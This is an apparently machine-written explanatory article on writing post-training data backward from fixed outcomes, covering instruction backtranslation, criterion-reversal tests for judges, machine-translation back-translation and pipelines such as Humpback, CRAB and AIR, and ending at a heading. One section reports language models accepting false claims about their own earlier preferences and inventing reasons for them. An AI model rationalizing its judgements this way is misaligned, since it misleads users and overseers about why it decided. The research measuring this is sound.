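# Training data written backward from a fixed outcome: instructions, criteria and rationales in synthetic alignment data

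## What does it mean to write training data backward from a fixed outcome?

Developers make a chat assistant in two stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to continue text from the web and from books. In post-training, the model learns from examples to answer questions and follow instructions. An example might be a request with a good reply, or two replies with a verdict on which is better. Many of these examples are synthetic data, meaning that other language models wrote them.

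Much synthetic data is written in reverse. The developer already has the end of the example (a finished reply, a verdict, a correct answer), and a model writes a beginning that fits it. The part that exists first and stays unchanged is the *fixed outcome*. Writing the missing part with the outcome in view is *backward generation*. Someone reading a question and answer in a dataset usually cannot tell which was written first.

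### The ordinary order

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) splits the classic post-training recipe into three steps. To illustrate them, suppose a user asks whether daily ibuprofen is safe for back pain.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts, each paired with a reply that somebody considers good, and trains the model to reproduce the reply given the prompt. Lambert sees this mostly as a way to teach format and prepare the model for instruction-following.

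The second step needs comparisons. The model writes two replies to the ibuprofen question. Reply A takes two sentences: not for long without asking a doctor, because daily use can harm the stomach and kidneys. Reply B gives the same advice in some 400 words, with an account of how the drug does the harm, a list of people who should avoid it, and links to four medical sources. An annotator picks B. The two replies and this label together form a *preference pair*, and from many such pairs the developer trains a *reward model*, which scores replies so that preferred ones score higher. Scores and choices usually connect through the Bradley–Terry model:

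P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A))

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Training raises this probability for the replies that annotators chose.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

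The instruction comes first, the response second and the judgement third. This is also the causal order, because the instruction prompts the response and something about the response prompts the judgement.

### The reversed order

Backward generation starts from whichever piece the developer happens to have.

| Fixed outcome | Written afterward | In the ibuprofen case |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Instruction | A clinic's web page on ibuprofen exists; a model writes the question it answers |
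| Preference label | Criterion | The label favours reply B; a model writes a standard by which B is better |
| Action record | Goal | A log shows an agent opening three drug-safety pages; a model writes the task those steps complete |
| Final answer | Reasoning | The correct advice is on file; a model writes the steps that lead to it |

*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2024) writes an ordinary, forward model as p(y|x), a distribution over responses y given an instruction x. A *backward model*, p(x|y), produces an instruction for a response that already exists. Building training pairs with a backward model is called instruction backtranslation. Hindsight relabeling replaces an agent's original goal with one that its actions achieved. An answer-conditioned rationale is reasoning produced by a model that has seen the answer.

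The added text has to meet stricter requirements in some of these practices than in others. An instruction only has to be one that the response answers. A page about the risks of ibuprofen answers a question about those risks, no matter who wrote the question or when. Much the same is true of a goal written for a set of recorded actions. But a criterion is supposed to be the standard by which B won, and a chain of reasoning is supposed to be a route that someone without the answer could have taken, so either can fit its outcome perfectly and still be false.

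### Why developers reverse the order

Researchers write training data backward mostly because outcomes are easier to find than the instructions or reasoning that would lead to them. Nguyen and colleagues began with 3,200 human-written examples, trained a backward model on them, took responses from a large open web corpus, and ended with 51,200 pairs. They point out that human annotation is hard to scale, while the web is full of text that could serve as responses to instructions nobody has written. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mathematics and similar fields, questions with expert-verified answers are abundant but step-by-step derivations are scarce. Agents also leave a log of every attempt, including the failed ones.

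Preference labels can also come without the criteria behind them. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, took 10,794 conversations from LMArena, a site where people compare replies from two chatbots and vote. The votes came without criteria, so they asked GPT-4o to supply some, and it produced 95,511 distinct ones. The alternative is to pay specialists to write rubrics, or lists of criteria, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, call costly and difficult to scale.

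Working forward from the criterion is possible but laborious. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a criterion such as citing primary sources, generates questions where it might matter, collects replies, and scores each reply twice, once with the criterion in the judge's prompt and once without. The medical dataset took 5.38 million judge calls and yielded about 2,000 preference pairs. The estimated bill was under $2,000, or roughly a dollar a pair, so at least for criteria, cost is a weaker argument for working backward than it was when experts were the only alternative.

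### One label, three reasons

Suppose a developer has the ibuprofen pair, with its label for B, and wants a criterion to go with it. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) includes a prompt for this kind of job: it marks one reply as preferred and requests specific, verifiable rubrics that the preferred reply satisfies more fully than the other. A model could return any of these:

- The user wants health claims backed by sources.
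- The user wants a full explanation rather than a quick answer.
- The user wants the warnings spelled out, including who should not take the drug.

All three statements fit, because a judge applying any of them picks B. For the same reason, all three would pass a consistency filter, which keeps a criterion only if a judge using it reproduces the known label. But a judge would pick a different winner under each statement if a later question had these three candidate replies: one sentence with a link to a clinical guideline, a page of explanation with no links, and a bare list of warnings.

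Wang and colleagues describe nearly the same case as "attribution ambiguity". In their example, the preferred answer cites primary sources, explains them more clearly and is longer, but the label doesn't identify which of these DPO should reinforce. More data does not remove the problem. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) inferred lists of principles from three public preference datasets and found that different procedures could produce lists that differed substantially in content but reproduced the labels equally well.

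In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what influenced annotators' choices. They used 12,249 comparisons of cited answers to scientific questions, judged by 102 researchers, and a regression that separates the effect of citations from those of length and content. A one-standard-deviation lead in the diversity of sources raised a reply's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same lead in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Extra length had no clear effect, and content that the other reply lacked raised the chance of winning by 4.2 points.

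*Search Arena* (2025), by contrast, found that users of search-backed chatbots tended to prefer replies with more citations, and that citations irrelevant to the claim helped almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). A model writing about reply B would probably start with "backed by sources". But depending on the annotator, the links may have counted for little, counted against B, or helped B almost regardless of their content.

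### The criterion-reversal test

To test whether a judge uses the criterion it is given, we can change the criterion while keeping the question and both replies the same. We compare the judge's choice under a criterion that favours B with its choice under one that favours A, for instance that the user wants a brief answer without references.

If the judge switches from B to A, it shows *criterion-following*, because its choice changed in the right direction when the criterion changed. If it picks B both times, and the second time explains that B opens with a brief summary and has links that are easy to skip, that is *post-hoc rationalization*, a reason made to fit a conclusion already settled on other grounds.

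The reversed criterion has to favour A, so withdrawing the old criterion is not enough. Under "The user does not care about sources", B could still win on its other merits. Reversing the criterion about warnings works badly for this pair because both replies contain a warning. It also helps to run each comparison with the replies in both orders, as Hou and colleagues did with their model judges, so that a bias toward one position is not mistaken for a judgement.

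A judge that ignores the criterion gets exactly one of the two directions right, so it scores 50% over a set of reversed pairs. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues built more than 20,000 examples this way in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024). In one example, the task is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion is to use nutritional and historical facts, the other is to discuss the economics, and each has a completion that fits it. Every model they tested scored near 50% without the criterion. When the criterion was included, the smallest Llama 3 base model scored 68% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 90%.

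A harsher version of the test added an instruction to ordinary preference data saying that the user was looking for bad examples, so a judge following it should overturn most of the original labels. GPT-4 Turbo still agreed with the original label on 39% of pairs from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). UltraRM, a reward model that had scored 88% on the reversed pairs, agreed with the original label on 72%. These models are old, and the percentages should not be applied to current ones. The more lasting lesson, from the gap between UltraRM's two results, is that a judge may switch readily between two decent replies but still fail to prefer a poor one when instructed to.

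Jia and colleagues ran a reversal test on real human votes. On topics kept out of training, GPT-4.1 chose correctly 95.7% of the time when the criterion agreed with the vote and 89.3% when it opposed the vote. The second figure is more informative because a judge can do well on the first by sharing the voters' taste. Since both figures cover the same pairs, GPT-4.1 must have reversed its choice correctly on at least 85% of them. The small model Qwen3-4B, tested without a criterion, scored 59.5% and 40.5%. These scores must add up to 100% because a judge given no criterion has no basis for reversing its choice.

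### Rationalized data and a rationalizing model

The claim that a dataset is full of rationalizations is separate from the claim that a model rationalizes, and the two need different evidence. Whether the data are rationalized depends on whether the writer of the reason already knew the verdict, and whether that reason actually led to the verdict. To find out if a model rationalizes, the reversal test has to be run on the model itself, because the claim is about its behaviour after training.

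Human-annotated data can contain rationalizations too. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI replies and justify their choices. On four trials per person, Wu secretly put the rejected reply on the justification page. Participants didn't notice in 91% of those 200 trials, and some defended in detail a reply they had just rejected. These justifications matched the genuine ones in length and writing time. So when annotators explain their labels afterward, they may not give the reasons that produced those labels.

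Training a model on rationalizations also does not necessarily make it rationalize. Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write criteria for both possible verdicts on every pair of replies. Where the user had picked a winner, half of the criteria therefore support the verdict the user rejected. Yet a 4-billion-parameter model trained on this data chose correctly 97.0% of the time when the criterion agreed with the human vote and 97.5% of the time when it disagreed. This is probably because each pair appeared with both verdicts, so only the criterion could determine which was correct. If the training set had included only the criteria that matched the actual votes, a model could have fitted many of the examples by picking the longer reply and ignoring the criterion. The test criteria came from the same GPT-4o procedure, and criteria that a user writes without seeing the replies could be harder for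 the model.

A model can also rationalize when nobody has shown that backward-written data are the cause. Wu calmly told fifteen language models that they had preferred a reply they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the claim in between 4% and 33% of trials. In a pilot case, DeepSeek-V3 had called a reply unhelpful and repetitive, but after the false attribution it praised the same reply for answering the user directly. This is rationalization, but the experiment did not examine the models' training data, so it offers no evidence about the cause.

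Peng and colleagues propose a causal link for reasoning. They argue that a model trained on reasoning written with the answer in view picks up a confident, linear style, which fails when the model later has to reason without knowing the answer. Reading the training data cannot settle whether this happens because, as they note, rationalized reasoning does not necessarily look worse or end in a wrong answer.

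## When is it statistically sound to write the input after the output?

Fine-tuning uses only the finished input-output pairs, so writing the output first matters only if it changes which pairs end up in the dataset. In principle it can leave them unchanged, but only under strict conditions. A short derivation shows what a model learns when those conditions fail.

### What a model learns from backward data

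Suppose users send instructions x with distribution p(x), and a good writer answers each with a reply y drawn from p(y|x). The developer wants the model to learn p(y|x). In backward collection, the developer instead draws a text y from a corpus with distribution p_data(y), and a backward model supplies an instruction from its own distribution q(x|y). The pairs then have the joint distribution p_data(y) q(x|y). Fine-tuning fits the probability of y given x, so with enough data and capacity the model arrives at

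p_learned(y|x) = p_data(y) q(x|y) / Σ p_data(y′) q(x|y′)

where the sum runs over all texts y′. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the learned conditional is proportional to p_data(y) q(x|y).

Bayes' rule puts the intended conditional in the same form: p(y|x) is proportional to p(y) p(x|y), where p(y) is the frequency of reply y across all requests and p(x|y) is the true posterior probability that reply y was an answer to instruction x. So the learned and intended conditionals agree for every instruction if the texts follow p(y) and q is the true posterior. If q is right but the texts don't follow p(y), the model learns p(y|x) multiplied by p_data(y)/p(y) and rescaled, which shifts probability toward replies that are overrepresented in the corpus.

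Developers have some freedom in choosing the mix of instructions. They can include a larger share of medical questions than users actually send, for example, because p(y|x) does not depend on how often x occurs. But the same mix has to account for both the texts in the corpus and the instructions the backward model generates for them.

All this applies to backward-written text that the model reads as input. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu et al., 2023) fine-tuned on generated instructions but computed the loss only on the responses, so the model wasn't trained to write like the backward model. Answer-conditioned rationales lack this protection because the model learns to produce the backward-written text itself.

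### A worked example

Suppose users send only two instructions about ibuprofen, "brief" and "detailed", equally often. Good replies to "brief" are short 90% of the time, and good replies to "detailed" are short 20% of the time, so 55% of replies are short overall. The true posterior probability that the instruction was "brief" is then 0.45/0.55 = 0.82 given a short reply and 0.05/0.45 = 0.11 given a long one.

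A backward model with these posteriors reproduces the forward data exactly when 55% of the texts are short. If 80% of the texts are long instead, short texts labelled "brief" make up 0.20 × 0.82 = 0.164 of the pairs, and long texts labelled "brief" make up 0.80 × 0.11 = 0.089. The learned chance of a short reply to "brief" is then 0.164/(0.164 + 0.089), or about 0.65 instead of 0.90.

| Training data | Chance of a short reply to "brief" | Chance of a short reply to "detailed" |
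|---|---|---|
| Forward pairs, or true posterior with 55% short texts | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| True posterior, 20% short texts | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Likeliest instruction every time, any mix of texts | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Instruction chosen without regard to the text, 20% short texts | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With the 80% corpus, the model still responds to the instruction. The odds of a short reply are 36 times higher under "brief" than under "detailed", as in the forward data, but long replies are now more common under both. A better backward model can't fix this. Since even "detailed" gets short replies 20% of the time, a corpus with 20% short texts looks as if everyone had asked for detail, and the only labelling consistent with those rates never uses "brief". The developer has to change the corpus, for instance by counting each short text 2.75 times and each long one 0.56 times, which restores the 0.90 probability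 of a short reply under "brief". This works for a property as simple as length, but nobody knows the right proportions for every property of a web page.

The third row of the table comes from a backward model that always picks the likeliest instruction. Every short text gets "brief" and every long one gets "detailed", so the instruction completely determines the length. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5, which here means squaring the backward model's probabilities and rescaling them, has a smaller effect. Even with the right corpus, though, it raises the learned chance of a short reply to "brief" from 0.90 to 0.99.

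At the opposite extreme, a backward model writes "Tell me about ibuprofen" for every text. Length then no longer depends on the instruction, so a model trained on these pairs can't learn how a request should affect length. It can learn only that 20% of texts about ibuprofen are short.

### Back-translation

Machine translation researchers faced this problem first. Statistical translation systems relied on the noisy channel model, which scores a candidate translation by multiplying the probability of the target sentence by the probability of the source given the target, the same product as above. Back-translation builds this product into the training data. To train an English–German system, a developer translates German text into English with a German–English system, then adds the pairs of synthetic English and genuine German to the training data. Researchers first tried this with statistical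 systems, but *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) notes that it proved much more effective with neural ones.

The neural version dates to Sennrich, Haddow and Birch's *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data* (2015). They added 3.6 million back-translated German sentences to 4.2 million human pairs and gained 2.8 to 3.4 points of BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human reference translation. The quality of the backward system mattered only moderately. When its BLEU score rose from 22.3 to 28.3, the final system's score rose from 26.0 to 26.6.

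Graça, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation*, rewrote the training loss in terms of p_data(y) and the backward model q(x|y), and concluded that q should match the true distribution of source sentences. Beam search, the usual method, isn't designed to do this, because it looks for the single most probable source sentence, as in the third row of the table. Sampling draws from the backward model's whole distribution.

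They then tested the idea on German–English data, training a backward model on one million pairs and hiding the real German side of another 4.9 million. Once they turned off label smoothing, a training technique that reserves some probability for every word, sampling produced word translations about as varied as those in the real German (an entropy of 2.93, against 2.91 for real sources and 2.60 for beam search). The forward model trained on these samples predicted held-out translations better than the one trained on beam output, but its BLEU scores were 0.5 to 2.2 points lower. These results are consistent with the derivation, because it concerns the whole distribution of outputs, whereas BLEU grades one output per sentence. A better match to p(y|x) may therefore not improve the metric a developer cares about.

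*Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) found the reverse for English–German with 24 million synthetic pairs, where sampling averaged 33.5 BLEU and beam search 31.8. But beam search did better when the backward model was trained on only 80,000 human pairs. Samples from a poor backward model contain too many errors, and even a good one sometimes adds material, such as "Mr President" at the start of a sentence. In practice, the best choice of q therefore depends on how reliable the backward model is.

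### Three ways to get it wrong

**The mix of outcomes can be wrong**, as in the example's 80% corpus. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* isolated the effect by using one backward model on two sets of target text. Added to 640,000 human pairs, back-translated news raised BLEU by 2.6 on a news test but by at most 1.2 on a mixed test of mainly parliamentary and web text. Back-translated text from the mixed source raised it by 2.2 on the news test and 2.7 on the mixed test. In Li and colleagues' instruction data, web passages averaged 1,722 characters, against 1,072 for the human-written seed responses. Filtering for quality did not remove the difference, since even the best-rated passages averaged 1,663. With agents, luck can also distort the mix, because a log records what an attempt happened to achieve.

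Instructions written backward from an output can be too specific or too vague. Given a clinic's page about a drug, a backward model can write an instruction that lists every point on the page, asking for the stomach risk, then the kidney risk, then who should avoid the drug, in four paragraphs with links. The instruction matches the page, but a model trained on many such pairs gets little practice in deciding how to answer a one-line question. Li and colleagues' raw generated instructions averaged 352 characters, compared with 148 for the human ones and 115 for the best-rated subset of the generated ones. Length is a crude measure of specificity, but a gap that large is at least a reason to read a sample.

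Sennrich and colleagues tested the extreme case of a vague input by pairing German sentences with a single dummy word as the source. Mixing these pairs one-to-one with human-translated pairs added only 0.4 to 0.5 BLEU for a single system. They warn that with too many dummy pairs the network "unlearns" its conditioning on the source. When they adapted a system to TED talks, German transcripts with the dummy source gave no gain, the same transcripts with back-translated sources added 1.2 BLEU, and real pairs added 2.9.

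Synthetic inputs can also be too uniform. *Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) found that back-translated source text had shorter sentences, slightly simpler syntax and a poorer vocabulary than natural text. For instructions, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cycle-Instruct* that a backward model trained on a small seed set reproduces the seed's style and topics in everything it generates. In the derivation's terms, the backward model's q is at best the posterior for the people who wrote the seed instructions.

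An instruction written after the output can leak part of the answer. For example, "Explain why daily ibuprofen can harm the stomach and kidneys" fits a clinic's page on ibuprofen, but a user with back pain who asks whether daily use is safe does not yet know about the kidneys. The model can then take the kidney risk from the prompt when it should have supplied that fact itself. The pair may even satisfy Bayes' rule, because the page is a good reply to that instruction, but users rarely write such instructions, which are common in the training data.

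Translation data show a measurable form of this. In *Tagged Back-Translation*, Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019) found that 5.9% of the words in the target sentence also appeared in the source in human English–German pairs, compared with 11.4% in back-translated pairs. Judging by its attention patterns, the model trained on back-translated pairs also seemed to translate more nearly word by word. Other traces of the writing process, known as annotation artifacts, can leak into training data in the same way.

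### Tagging the synthetic part

Most pipelines mix backward pairs with some human ones. If the pairs aren't labeled by origin, the model learns a blend of the two conditional distributions. Caswell and colleagues put a reserved token in front of every back-translated source, which makes the pair's origin an extra input. The model can then learn separate conditional distributions for synthetic and human pairs while still learning about the target language from both. The developer leaves the token out when translating real text.

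On English–German, average BLEU was 32.1 with human pairs only, 33.1 with untagged back-translations and 34.8 with tagged ones. On English–French, where human pairs were plentiful, the scores were 32.8, 29.2 and 34.1, so untagged back-translations lowered BLEU and tagged ones raised it. The French result comes from one run per setting, without tuning. When Caswell and colleagues added the tag at translation time, copying from the source rose from 8.9% to 10.7% and BLEU fell by 2.9 points, so the model had associated the tag with some of the synthetic data's defects.

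*Tagged Back-translation Revisited* (Marie, Rubino and Fujita, 2020) separated test sentences by whether the source was original writing or a human translation. Translated text ("translationese") tends to be simpler and more standardized, so it resembles back-translated input. On originals in the 2014 English–French test, untagged back-translation cut BLEU from 38.2 to 26.1, and tagging brought it to 39.7. On the translated half of the same test, untagged back-translation raised BLEU by 6.1 points. With only 200,000 human-translated sentence pairs, back-translation helped on both kinds of text and the tag made little difference.

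That drop in BLEU is too large to ignore, but it doesn't directly measure a drop in quality, and how much of it is a real loss is disputed. *On the Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained with Back Translation* reports that professional translators found improvements on original text too. When the source is original, the reference is a translation, so BLEU can penalize output for sounding more natural than the reference. The same doubt applies to the tag's apparent repair, because leaving the tag off may steer the model back toward the translated style of the references.

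Li and colleagues applied tagging to instruction data. They added a sentence about answering in the style of an AI assistant to the human examples, and a sentence about answering with knowledge from web search to the backtranslated ones. Such tags limit how far errors in p_data and q spread, provided there are enough human pairs to define the untagged behaviour, but they don't correct those errors.

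### Does the direction of collection matter?

*Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) treats the back-translation tag as a rough marker of pairs whose target side is the original, and so was written first. Work on causal learning gives a reason this order could matter even when every pair is good.

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes predicting an effect from its cause (causal) from predicting a cause from its effect (anticausal). Reading a handwritten digit is anticausal, because the intention to write a 7 produced the image. The paper's central assumption is that the distribution of the cause and the mechanism that turns cause into effect carry no information about each other, so one can change while the other stays the same. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021)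 applies the distinction to text, where the cause is typically whichever of the input and output was written first. Annotators for the question-answering dataset SQuAD wrote questions for passages they already had, so answering those questions is anticausal. Natural Questions began with search queries, so answering them is causal.

An instruction-following model trained on backward pairs also predicts a cause, the text, from an effect, the instruction. In the ibuprofen example, a model trained on forward data still learns a 0.90 chance of a short reply to "brief" when 80% of the instructions are "detailed". With backward data in which 80% of the texts are long, it learns a 0.65 chance. A skewed sample of causes doesn't change the probability of the effect given the cause, but it does change the probability of the cause given the effect. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) states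 that conditionals should stay invariant only in the causal direction. For the anticausal case, Schölkopf and colleagues give the Bayes correction used earlier to reweight short and long texts.

Instruction backtranslation is a harder case because it usually combines both directions. The seed pairs are forward, and the developer adds outputs from a different distribution. Schölkopf and colleagues list the required assumption for this combination as "not clear", because one first has to decide what changed. Li and colleagues' web passages may be longer because they answer questions that need longer answers. If so, p(y|x) is unchanged and only the backward model needs adjusting. But web authors may also write longer answers to the same questions, in which case a model trained on the corpus would learn a different way of answering. We can't tell from the lengths alone which explanation is right.

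Jin and colleagues looked for signs of causal direction in six translation datasets by compressing each in both orders. In five, the description was shorter when the original came first, although they had no way to test significance. In a more controlled experiment, they enciphered English by shifting each letter 13 places, then treated each side in turn as the effect and added noise to it. Predicting the effect from the cause scored 19.2 and 17.1 BLEU in the two versions, while predicting the cause from the effect scored 7.8 and 8.0. The lower scores are relevant to backward data, where the errors also fall on the side that the forward model reads.

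Jin and colleagues also compared published results. Extra unlabelled inputs improved anticausal tasks by 1.70 points on average and causal tasks by 0.04, while adapting a model to a new domain gained 1.26 points on anticausal tasks and 5.18 on causal ones. Both patterns fit the theory, but they acknowledge possible selection bias and did not cover methods that add extra outputs, such as back-translation. Their survey therefore supports the claim that causal direction has detectable effects in text data, but it does not measure how much performance an instruction-tuned model loses as a result.

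*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) repeats earlier advice to record the direction of each pair when collecting it, and perhaps to give it to the model as a prefix. This takes almost no effort in a synthetic pipeline, because the developer knows which half came first, but the direction becomes hard to reconstruct once someone merges the datasets.

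## How does instruction backtranslation work, and what do its gains show?

Humpback, from 2023, is the best-known pipeline for instruction backtranslation. Its models and judge are long out of date, but most later methods keep its overall procedure and change one step.

### Humpback, step by step

Li and colleagues started with LLaMA, a language model from Meta. Their seed data were 3,200 human-written pairs from OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced set of conversations, and their candidate responses were 502,000 passages from ClueWeb, a large crawl of web pages.

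1. They cut the web pages into passages, each the text under one heading, and removed duplicates and passages that looked like low-quality text.
2. They fine-tuned LLaMA on the seed pairs in reverse and had this backward model write an instruction for every passage.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of LLaMA on the seed pairs in the normal order and prompted it to rate every candidate pair on a five-point scale.
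4. They fine-tuned LLaMA on the seed pairs plus the best-rated candidates, then had this better model rate all the candidates again.
5. They trained the final model on the seed pairs and the second selection, which kept the 41,821 pairs that scored at least 4.5.

The seed and web examples carried different system prompts, the tags described earlier. Li and colleagues used both prompts together at test time and got a win rate of 66.5%, against 60.0% for a model trained and tested without system prompts. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

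The selection step mattered much more. Adding more unselected pairs did not improve the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model's win rate, while adding more selected pairs raised it steadily. The selected pairs were no better than human-written ones when used alone, and the large gains came from combining the two. Training on the selected pairs helped even though the rating model was not very precise and let some poor pairs through.

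The main results come from AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answer with one from text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model. The 65-billion-parameter Humpback won 83.7% of these comparisons. Guanaco, trained on 9,000 OpenAssistant examples, won 71.8% at the same size, and LIMA, trained on 1,000 hand-picked examples, won 62.7%. At 33 billion parameters, Humpback won 79.8% and Guanaco 66.0%. A version of Humpback built on the newer LLaMA 2 won 87.9%, behind Meta's LLaMA 2 Chat at 92.7%, which was trained with over a million annotated examples.

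On a set of 251 test prompts, adding the web data turned 41 of the seed model's failures into successes, 30 of them on requests for information or advice. Li and colleagues also report that Humpback did poorly on instructions that specify a format, such as ASCII art. The model seems more likely to have learned to give fuller answers than to follow instructions more closely, although 41 prompts are too few to settle it.

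### Rewriting the response

Web passages are rarely good replies as they stand. A clinic's page may open with a greeting and list opening hours without ever directly answering the reader's question. Nguyen and colleagues therefore added a step after the filter. They gave Llama-2-70B-chat the generated instruction and the web text, and asked it to improve the text as a response. They call the resulting method back-and-forth translation.

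They then fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on different versions of the data and measured win rates against text-davinci-003. Filtering alone gave 87.4%, rewriting alone 90.5%, and both together 91.7%. Humpback's data, with somewhat fewer pairs, gave 88.2%.

Nguyen and colleagues used 25,600 instructions to test whether the chat model was drawing on the web text or ignoring it and supplying its own answer, which would make this ordinary distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. The model trained on rewritten web text won 90.2% of comparisons, while the one trained on the chat model's unaided answers to the same instructions won 87.6%, so the web text contributed something. On MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1, the rewritten responses scored 0.34 against the unaided answers, and the original web text scored 0.03.

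In *REInstruct*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2024) used a smaller model and found a much larger effect. They selected web passages by simple rules, such as requiring four to ten paragraphs that open with an imperative or a present participle. These rules mostly selected how-to advice. They generated instructions with a backward model, then rewrote the responses with a model trained on 4,000 examples from ChatGPT. About 78% of the words in the rewritten responses also appear in the source passage.

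| Training data for LLaMA 7B | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|
| 3,000 seed pairs only | 61.7% |
| Seed pairs + 8,000 REInstruct pairs | 63.8% |
| Same, with passages chosen at random | 61.4% |
| Same, with a seed-trained model answering the instructions itself | 59.8% |
| Same, with a seed-trained model doing the rewriting | 56.6% |
| Same, with no rewriting | 49.2% |

Without rewriting, the synthetic pairs considerably hurt performance. The full pipeline beat the seed data by only about 2 points (nearly 4 with 32,000 pairs), and even that gain depended on a rewriter trained on ChatGPT's output.

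Chen and colleagues also rebuilt Humpback with their own web corpus and LLaMA 7B, and it too scored 49.2%, well below the seed data alone. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' results. The difference in corpus may explain the conflict, since ClueWeb favours popular, well-edited pages. But Nguyen and colleagues also used an open corpus, and their filtered, unrewritten data performed about as well as Humpback's. They generated and filtered the instructions with a 70-billion-parameter model, so another possible explanation is that a 7-billion-parameter model is too weak a filter. Either way, the original recipe seems less robust than one would expect from its headline results.

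Rewriting also means that the web text is no longer a fixed outcome, because the final response is written after the instruction and depends on it. Only the topic and much of the content still come from the web text, which existed before the instruction.

### Adding constraints the response already meets

A user may ask for a reply of under 200 words, in bullet points, that mentions a particular drug. Developers usually make training data for such requests by adding constraints to an instruction and having a strong model answer it. The strong model often misses some of the constraints, so a model trained on the resulting pair learns to miss them too.

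Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*, avoid this by working backward. They took 4,500 existing instruction–response pairs with long responses and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct list constraints that each response already satisfied. The same model then checked its list against the response and dropped any constraints the response didn't meet. Language models count badly, so a script measured properties such as length and filled in a template, for instance with a word range containing the true count. They then combined six to eight constraints at a time to produce CRAB, a dataset of 13,500 examples.

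Writing constraints to fit existing responses should work because, across the dataset, the constraints predict a property of the responses, so a model has to use them to fit the data well. For example, a 350-word response might be paired with a limit of 300 to 400 words, and an 800-word response with a limit of 700 to 900. But a model can learn from these constraints only about properties that already vary among the responses, which explains the method's main weakness. CRAB-trained models did markedly worse on style constraints, such as writing like Shakespeare, than models trained on data in which the constraint came first. Qi and colleagues think this is because the original responses varied little in style.

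Deriving the constraints from a finished response may also protect the quality of the writing. Qi and colleagues generated responses to 100 instructions with and without the constraints, and GPT-4o gave full marks less often to the responses written under constraints.

On IFEval, a set of 541 instructions with constraints that a program can check, Mistral 7B scored 54.5 when trained on CRAB and 52.7 when trained on data from instruction backtranslation, where a model writes the task and the constraints together. FollowBench's instructions carry from one to five constraints, and on its harder levels the model scored 32.8 with CRAB and 29.3 with the backtranslation data.

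Part of this advantage may come from the training method. CRAB models also learned the reverse task, writing the constraints c given the instruction x and response y, by minimizing −log P(c|x, y). Without this extra objective, the IFEval score fell to 52.1, slightly below the instruction-backtranslation model's, but the score on the harder FollowBench levels rose to 33.5.

In *AIR*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) look for constraints that the model being trained does not yet meet. They generate an initial instruction from a web document and edit the document to read like a reply. The model answers the instruction, and a larger model compares this answer with the document and adds a constraint that the answer misses. For example, if the document gives doses in a table and the answer gives them in prose, the new constraint might require a table. After up to five rounds, the larger model writes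 a new response to replace the document, which was not written to satisfy the full instruction.

Liu and colleagues compared this method with earlier ones by taking models that had already had some instruction tuning and training them further on 10,000 pairs of each kind. The FollowBench figures here are the percentage of instructions for which the model met every constraint. AlpacaEval 2 is a later version of the chat comparison, and it corrects for response length.

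| Added data | Llama 3 8B: FollowBench | Llama 3 8B: AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5 7B: FollowBench | Qwen2.5 7B: AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 8.9 | 47.7 | 10.9 |
| Plain backtranslation | 21.2 | 1.0 | 21.6 | 1.8 |
| Back-and-forth translation | 44.7 | 10.1 | 45.3 | 12.6 |
| CRAB | 39.9 | 9.1 | 41.5 | 9.7 |
| AIR | 50.7 | 21.0 | 59.1 | 32.4 |

Plain backtranslation roughly halved the FollowBench scores. This test was harsher than Humpback's recipe because the training data included no human-written seed pairs. CRAB lowered the scores too, although it had greatly improved untuned models in Qi and colleagues' experiments. A dataset that teaches an untuned model to follow constraints may do little for a model that already follows them fairly well.

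AIR's advantage has at least two sources, the initial instructions and the constraints added to them. In a separate experiment, with Llama 3 first tuned on a different general dataset, the FollowBench score began at 34.9. It rose to 46.4 with the initial instructions alone, then to 53.8 after two rounds of constraints, and changed little after that. More than half of the improvement therefore came before the method's distinctive step, adding constraints. The score also depended on how Liu and colleagues chose the constraints. It was 47.6 when the constraints were written without looking at the model's answer, 50.6 when they came from comparing that answer with the larger model's, and 54.2 when they came from comparing it with the document.

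### One text, a true instruction and a false one

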